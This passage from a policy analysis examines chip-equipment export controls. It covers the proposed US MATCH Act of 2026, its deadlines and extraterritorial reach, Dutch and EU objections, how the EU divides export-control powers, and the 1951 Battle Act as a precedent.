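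In practice, governments tend to object to the same proposals because they share intelligence, alliances and industries. If 20 of the 42 members always took the same position, there would be only 23 separate decisions, and the chance of consensus would rise to 63% (0.98²³), even though each government was as likely to object as before. Diplomats also bargain before anyone decides, so a doubtful government may settle for an amendment. Both effects make consensus more likely than the formula suggests. But a government that objects to one control on chipmaking equipment will probably object to the next for the same reason, so trying again a year later may not help.

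One determined opponent changes the sum completely. If a single member objects to 90% of proposals and the others still object to 2%, the chances are as follows:

| Members | Everyone objects 2% of the time | One member objects 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43% | 4% |
| 6 | 89% | 9% |

Cutting the group from 42 members to six hardly helps if the opponent is one of the six. Removing only the opponent from the larger group raises the chance of agreement from 4% to 44% (0.98⁴¹). An opponent who objects every time reduces that chance to zero in a group of any size. Russia has come close to doing this at Wassenaar since 2022. In a group of six, the Netherlands could do the same on immersion machines, and the other members could not remove it without losing control of those machines.

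### The MATCH Act

Members of the US Congress have proposed a way around such a veto. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If a government missed the deadline, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American law to that country's equipment makers. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House in April 2026, and two senators from each party introduced a similar one eleven days later.

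As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would have US officials list equipment that China and other "countries of concern" do not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The list would include all immersion machines from the start. Officials would also list the Chinese plants to cut off, including every plant that Huawei or Hua Hong owns or has ever owned, although Hua Hong is a contract manufacturer known mainly for simpler chips. The bill would thus go well beyond the existing controls, which let Chinese plants buy most equipment for less advanced chips.

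American diplomats would then ask each "allied supplier country" to stop selling the listed equipment to China and to stop supplying or servicing the listed plants. The term covers any country that makes such equipment and is not a country of concern. Japan and the Netherlands clearly qualify. Germany might too, because the bill covered components, and a later version told officials to consider optics and lasers. A government does not apply to join, and it could leave only if its country stopped making the equipment.

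The deadline has moved back and forth:

| Version | Deadline for allies | Possible extension | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April 2026 | 150 days | 90 days | 240 days |
| Senate bill, 13 April | 150 days | 90 days | 240 days |
| House committee version, April | 240 days | 60 days | 300 days |
| Amendment offered to the House defence bill, June | 240 days | 60 days | 300 days |
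| Defence package as reported in early December | 150 days | Not reported | Not reported |

Even a willing government could find 150 days too short. Japan and the Netherlands both took longer than that after their understanding with Washington in January 2023. But every extra month gives Chinese firms more time to stockpile, as they did then. The bill would therefore require officials who wanted an extension to explain to Congress what they were doing to prevent stockpiling.

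If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department could restrict the American parts in that country's machines, such as the light sources that ASML builds in California, or claim authority over the whole machine. American law usually covers a foreign-made product only if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, often 25%. The bill sets this share at zero and also covers any machine containing a chip presumed to be made with American tools or technology, which in practice is nearly every machine.

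The U.S. House committee's version of the bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would also have the Commerce Department write directly to the heads of foreign equipment companies, setting out their obligations and the penalties for breaking them. In ASML's case, this would bypass the Dutch government.

An ally that aligned its rules later could get the American controls lifted. However, US officials would decide whether those rules met the standard, and would have to restore the controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. In the committee's version, weakening includes a change in how the ally handles licences, so the Dutch government could keep an identical list and still fail if US officials found that it was approving too many applications. This closes a gap in the licence exception of September 2024, which depended on countries'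 lists but not on their licensing decisions.

Allies would have a limited role in writing the list. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the June text, required American officials to consult allies when identifying the equipment and plants but gave allies no vote. Officials would repeat the review every year, so a government that aligned its law in 2027 might have to change it again in 2028. The Act would expire after five years.

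South Korea would get some protection, because the countrywide restrictions on sales to China exempt existing plants that foreign companies own and operate there. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore continue to equip theirs. The exemption does not cover new plants or replace the annual American licences on which both companies depend.

### How the bill reached the defence package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), which lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors. Few such bills get a vote of their own, so supporters sought to attach it to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A president who disliked the MATCH Act would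 then have to veto the whole defence bill to stop it.

By July, the three main bills on China's access to chips were expected to enter the Senate's defence bill together, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Two of them concern AI chips rather than the machines that make them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last committee chairman whose approval the package needed gave it on 3 December. Negotiators had already softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so.

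On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the bill too broad and thought it might slip to the next year. Later that day a senior House Republican published the defence bill, which was more than 4,000 pages long and included a version of the MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Act was close to passing, but both chambers still had to approve the package and the president had to sign it.

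Chris McGuire, a White House official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the published text was weaker than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today. If the text became law on 31 December with a 150-day deadline, allies would have until 30 May 2027.

### The sponsors' case

The bill's supporters say that American companies have given up sales that foreign competitors can still make. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the stated goal as closing gaps that let China buy advanced tools from non-American suppliers and put US producers at a disadvantage. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) less accurately describes the problem as allies buying American technology and reselling it to China. Resale happens, but the larger gap is in machines that Dutch and Japanese firms make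 themselves. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* adds the security argument that adversaries should not be able to buy "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build.

Supporters also distrust the executive branch. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Biden administration updated the chip controls every year, whereas when the bill appeared, the Trump administration had made no substantive update since December 2024. The November 2026 rule on remote access ended that pause for chips but did not restrict more equipment. A statute with a deadline would make it harder for any president to delay new controls or trade them away in talks with Beijing.

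For that reason, the bill could even appeal to allies that worry about Washington relaxing its own rules, as it did with the H200. The other parts of the package would limit its freedom to do so. Faisal reports that they would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. But Washington could still approve sales of the H200, which is a generation older, case by case, so it would be accepting looser limits on chips than it demands from others on machines.

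A common deadline would also mean that neither Japan nor the Netherlands had to risk imposing restrictions first. It would help governments that agree about the danger to act together, but it would force the others to go along.

### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government opposes the bill. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that it went "way too far" and that he would ask the US administration not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He and Prime Minister Jetten promised to do all they could to stop it, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. His priority was to get the bill out of the defence package (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*).

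The main objection is sovereignty. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". This argument is strongest against a US claim to control a Dutch machine because it contains an ordinary chip made with American tools. It is weaker against limits on light sources exported from California, since any country may attach conditions to its own exports. The bill would allow both methods, and limiting light sources could hurt ASML almost as much as controlling its machines directly.

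The economic objection is that Europe's chip industry would lose ground. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, but that is nearly all the company expects to earn in China this year, so the actual loss should be smaller. The sponsors answer that American companies would face the same restrictions. But the House committee's version also barred officials from using an extension in a way that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to allied ones. Although no American firm competes with ASML in lithography, Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research, so Japanese officials could fairly ask whether this clause protects security or American market share.

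The Dutch security argument is less obvious, because the Netherlands justifies its own controls on security grounds. Sjoerdsma complains that Washington would be deciding a matter of Dutch national security. As the Nexperia dispute suggests, China could retaliate against an American rule by cutting off supplies to Dutch or German factories, and the Netherlands would then bear the consequences of a decision its own ministers had not made. Its government could also find it harder to adjust its response, since it could not offer Beijing relief from a rule it had not imposed.

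The Dutch might still agree in the end. Stan points out that they criticised American restrictions in 2023 and introduced their own controls later that year. A government that privately wanted a control might welcome being able to blame Washington for it, though a minister who wanted that excuse would probably not promise to lobby against enforcement as well.

The Dutch have tried to make the dispute a European one. Sjoerdsma said he would raise it with EU trade ministers on 30 November, and ten Dutch lawmakers proposed a motion calling on the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. That week Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another. His statement supports the Dutch on procedure but does not address how strict the controls should be.

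### Who decides in the European Union

Maroš Šefčovič speaks for the EU as its trade commissioner, but he cannot grant or refuse ASML an export licence. The EU treaties give trade policy to the Union and leave national security to each member state. Controls on dual-use goods concern both, so the 2021 regulation divides responsibility for them between the EU and its member states.

| Decision | Who makes it |
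|---|---|
| Common list of controlled goods | The Commission updates it; Parliament or the member states can object |
| Extra national controls | Each member state, for reasons such as public security |
| Individual licences | The authorities of the exporter's member state |
| Prosecution | Each member state |
| Sanctions on a foreign country or company | All member states, by unanimity |

The Commission updates the common list mainly to reflect what the export control regimes agree on. In September 2025 it also added quantum and chipmaking technologies that Russia had kept off Wassenaar's list. Exporters in all 27 EU countries now need a licence for these goods, but Dutch and German officials can still reach different decisions on the same machine.

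National controls can also have effects elsewhere in the Union. If the Netherlands publishes a control on a type of lens, German authorities can require a licence for the same lens when they believe it may go to a use that threatens public security. They have to notify the exporter, so the Dutch control does not automatically become German law. This power makes it harder for a company to avoid a control by exporting through a member state with looser rules.

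EU governments normally vote on trade law by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population. The Netherlands has about 4% and Germany about 19%, so the two countries at the centre of Europe's lithography industry could lose such a vote even if they voted together. National governments decide on export licences, however, so the Dutch government could approve ASML's sales to China even if all 25 countries besides the Netherlands and Germany wanted them stopped, unless the EU had adopted a ban.

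The Netherlands and Germany therefore need their own seats in a chip regime, but giving seats only to them would leave out the European Commission, which maintains the EU's common control list. The Australia Group admits the EU alongside its member states. A small regime could likewise admit the Commission alongside the two countries, though this would add another veto if the regime kept the consensus rule.

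The EU also has ways to resist American law. A 1996 regulation, the Blocking Statute, forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the EU added the MATCH Act to it, ASML would face conflicting laws, as it already risks doing under China's counter-legislation. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, seems better suited. It allows trade countermeasures against a country that uses economic pressure to change a decision by the EU or a member state, and a deadline for changing Dutch export law could well qualify. A qualified majority of member states would have to find that coercion had occurred, and some might hesitate to start a trade dispute with Washington to protect sales to China.

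### The precedent of 1951

The US Congress has threatened allies over their exports once before. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act after its sponsor, Representative Laurie Battle, required the United States to end military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly let embargoed goods reach the Soviet bloc. The president could continue the aid if ending it would clearly harm American security, but not if the goods were weapons or nuclear materials.

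Presidents used that exception. In 1952 President Truman continued aid to Denmark after it delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union under an earlier contract. The United States never cut off an ally under the law, because the aid was meant to strengthen Western Europe against the Soviet Union and ending it would have hurt both the ally and the United States. European governments could see this, and CoCom's members cut the embargo list by more than half between 1952 and 1958, while the law was in force.

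The threat in the MATCH Act is easier to carry out because the penalty would achieve what Washington wanted from the Dutch. If the Commerce Department applied American law to ASML, China would lose access to the machines. The bill also gives officials less discretion than the 1951 law gave presidents, allowing them one extension and no permanent exceptions. The Dutch request for non-enforcement would test these limits. In 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it had written that rule itself, and a statute that requires regular reports to Congress would be harder to ignore.

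Carrying out the threat would still hurt the United States later, because foreign equipment makers would have more reason to design out American parts. The 1951 law lost leverage as American aid to Western Europe fell during the 1950s. Leverage based on American components could shrink in the same way, though replacing a light source takes much longer than giving up a grant.

### Would a shared regime give influence back?

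Just Security argues that a common regime would make American extraterritorial rules redundant. The change would be political as well as legal, because allies would regain a say over what their companies sell. The counterargument is that a regime formed under the threat of the MATCH Act would only commit the allies to American policy.

Which side is right depends on what happens when the members fail to agree. If strictness were measured from 0 to 10, the Netherlands might have controls at 4 and be content with them, while the United States wanted 9. Under a consensus rule with no outside threat, the Dutch could refuse any change and stay at 4. But suppose a Dutch refusal led the United States to apply its own law, which would reach only 8 in practice because some machines can be made without American parts. The Dutch would prefer a common control of 7, so they would vote for it. The regime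 would record a consensus, although the Dutch agreed only because using their veto would have left them worse off.

A veto protects a member only if the others cannot get what they want without its consent. To give allies real influence, the United States would have to promise not to apply its law to their companies when the regime's members had not agreed on controls. The MATCH Act includes no such commitment. Under the act, Washington would revise the list each year, judge whether allied rules had the "same practical effect" as its own, and restore its controls if it was dissatisfied.

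Allies would still benefit somewhat from acting under their own law. ASML would deal with Dutch officials, who know the company and answer to the Dutch parliament, and the Netherlands could choose the legal form of its rules. The American exemptions of December 2024 already left Japan and the Netherlands this freedom. But the MATCH Act is partly a response to how they used it, so they had that freedom only while Congress tolerated the results.

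Allies still have bargaining power because Washington needs their help to stop smuggling and restrain their engineers, so the ratification argument goes too far if it implies that they have none. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) calls a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". It would also require officials to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy before acting against a particular country. The softer servicing rule shows that the text was open to negotiation, although allies have less security when they must lobby Congress than they would with a vote.

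A workable bargain would have to limit both sides. The allies could accept a common list with a presumption of denial, and the United States could suspend its extraterritorial rules while the allies applied it. A panel drawn from several members, instead of the Commerce Department alone, could judge whether a government's licensing had become too lax. The United States would also have to accept a common rule for its own chip sales, so that it could not ask the Netherlands to refuse China a machine while selling China the processors those machines help make. Congress could write the suspension into law. But an American president would probably want proof that allied controls worked before accepting it, and the Dutch would want the suspension promised before they tightened their controls. The two governments could act on the same day, with the suspension ending automatically if the panel found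 a serious breach.
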